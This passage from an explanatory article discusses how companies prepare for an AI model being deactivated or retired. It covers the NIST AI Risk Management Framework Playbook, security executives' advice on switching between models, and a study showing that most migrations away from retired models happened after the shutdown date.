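In the United States, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary. O'Brien and colleagues refer readers to its accompanying Playbook, which has recommendations for organisations that may need to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" AI systems whose performance or results are inconsistent with their intended use. These apply to the online shop as well as the developer, because the shop might have to turn off its own assistant even when the underlying model is working normally. The framework also advises organisations to set reasonable limits on risk where no established guidelines exist. A developer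 could use these limits to decide in advance when to shut a model down.

### Do organisations prepare?

The suspension of Fable 5 seems to have made some companies take the problem more seriously. In IT Brew's *Should companies plan to switch AI models?*, Victor Wieczorek, an executive at the security company GuidePoint Security, said many people were now planning better than ever. He suggested a company that relies on one model could consider a mix of new, older and open-weight models, some run on its own computers. Joanna Chen, head of security at the password manager company Dashlane, recommended building systems that let staff replace the model.

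These are the opinions of two security professionals, one of whom works for a company that sells security advice, and neither gave figures. Planning to switch is also easier than maintaining a working backup.

In Kim's study of public code, most switches away from retired models came after the shutdown date. Businesses may do better than the hobby projects in that study, but a business that misses a deadline announced two months ahead is unlikely to have a tested replacement ready for a correction that comes without warning.
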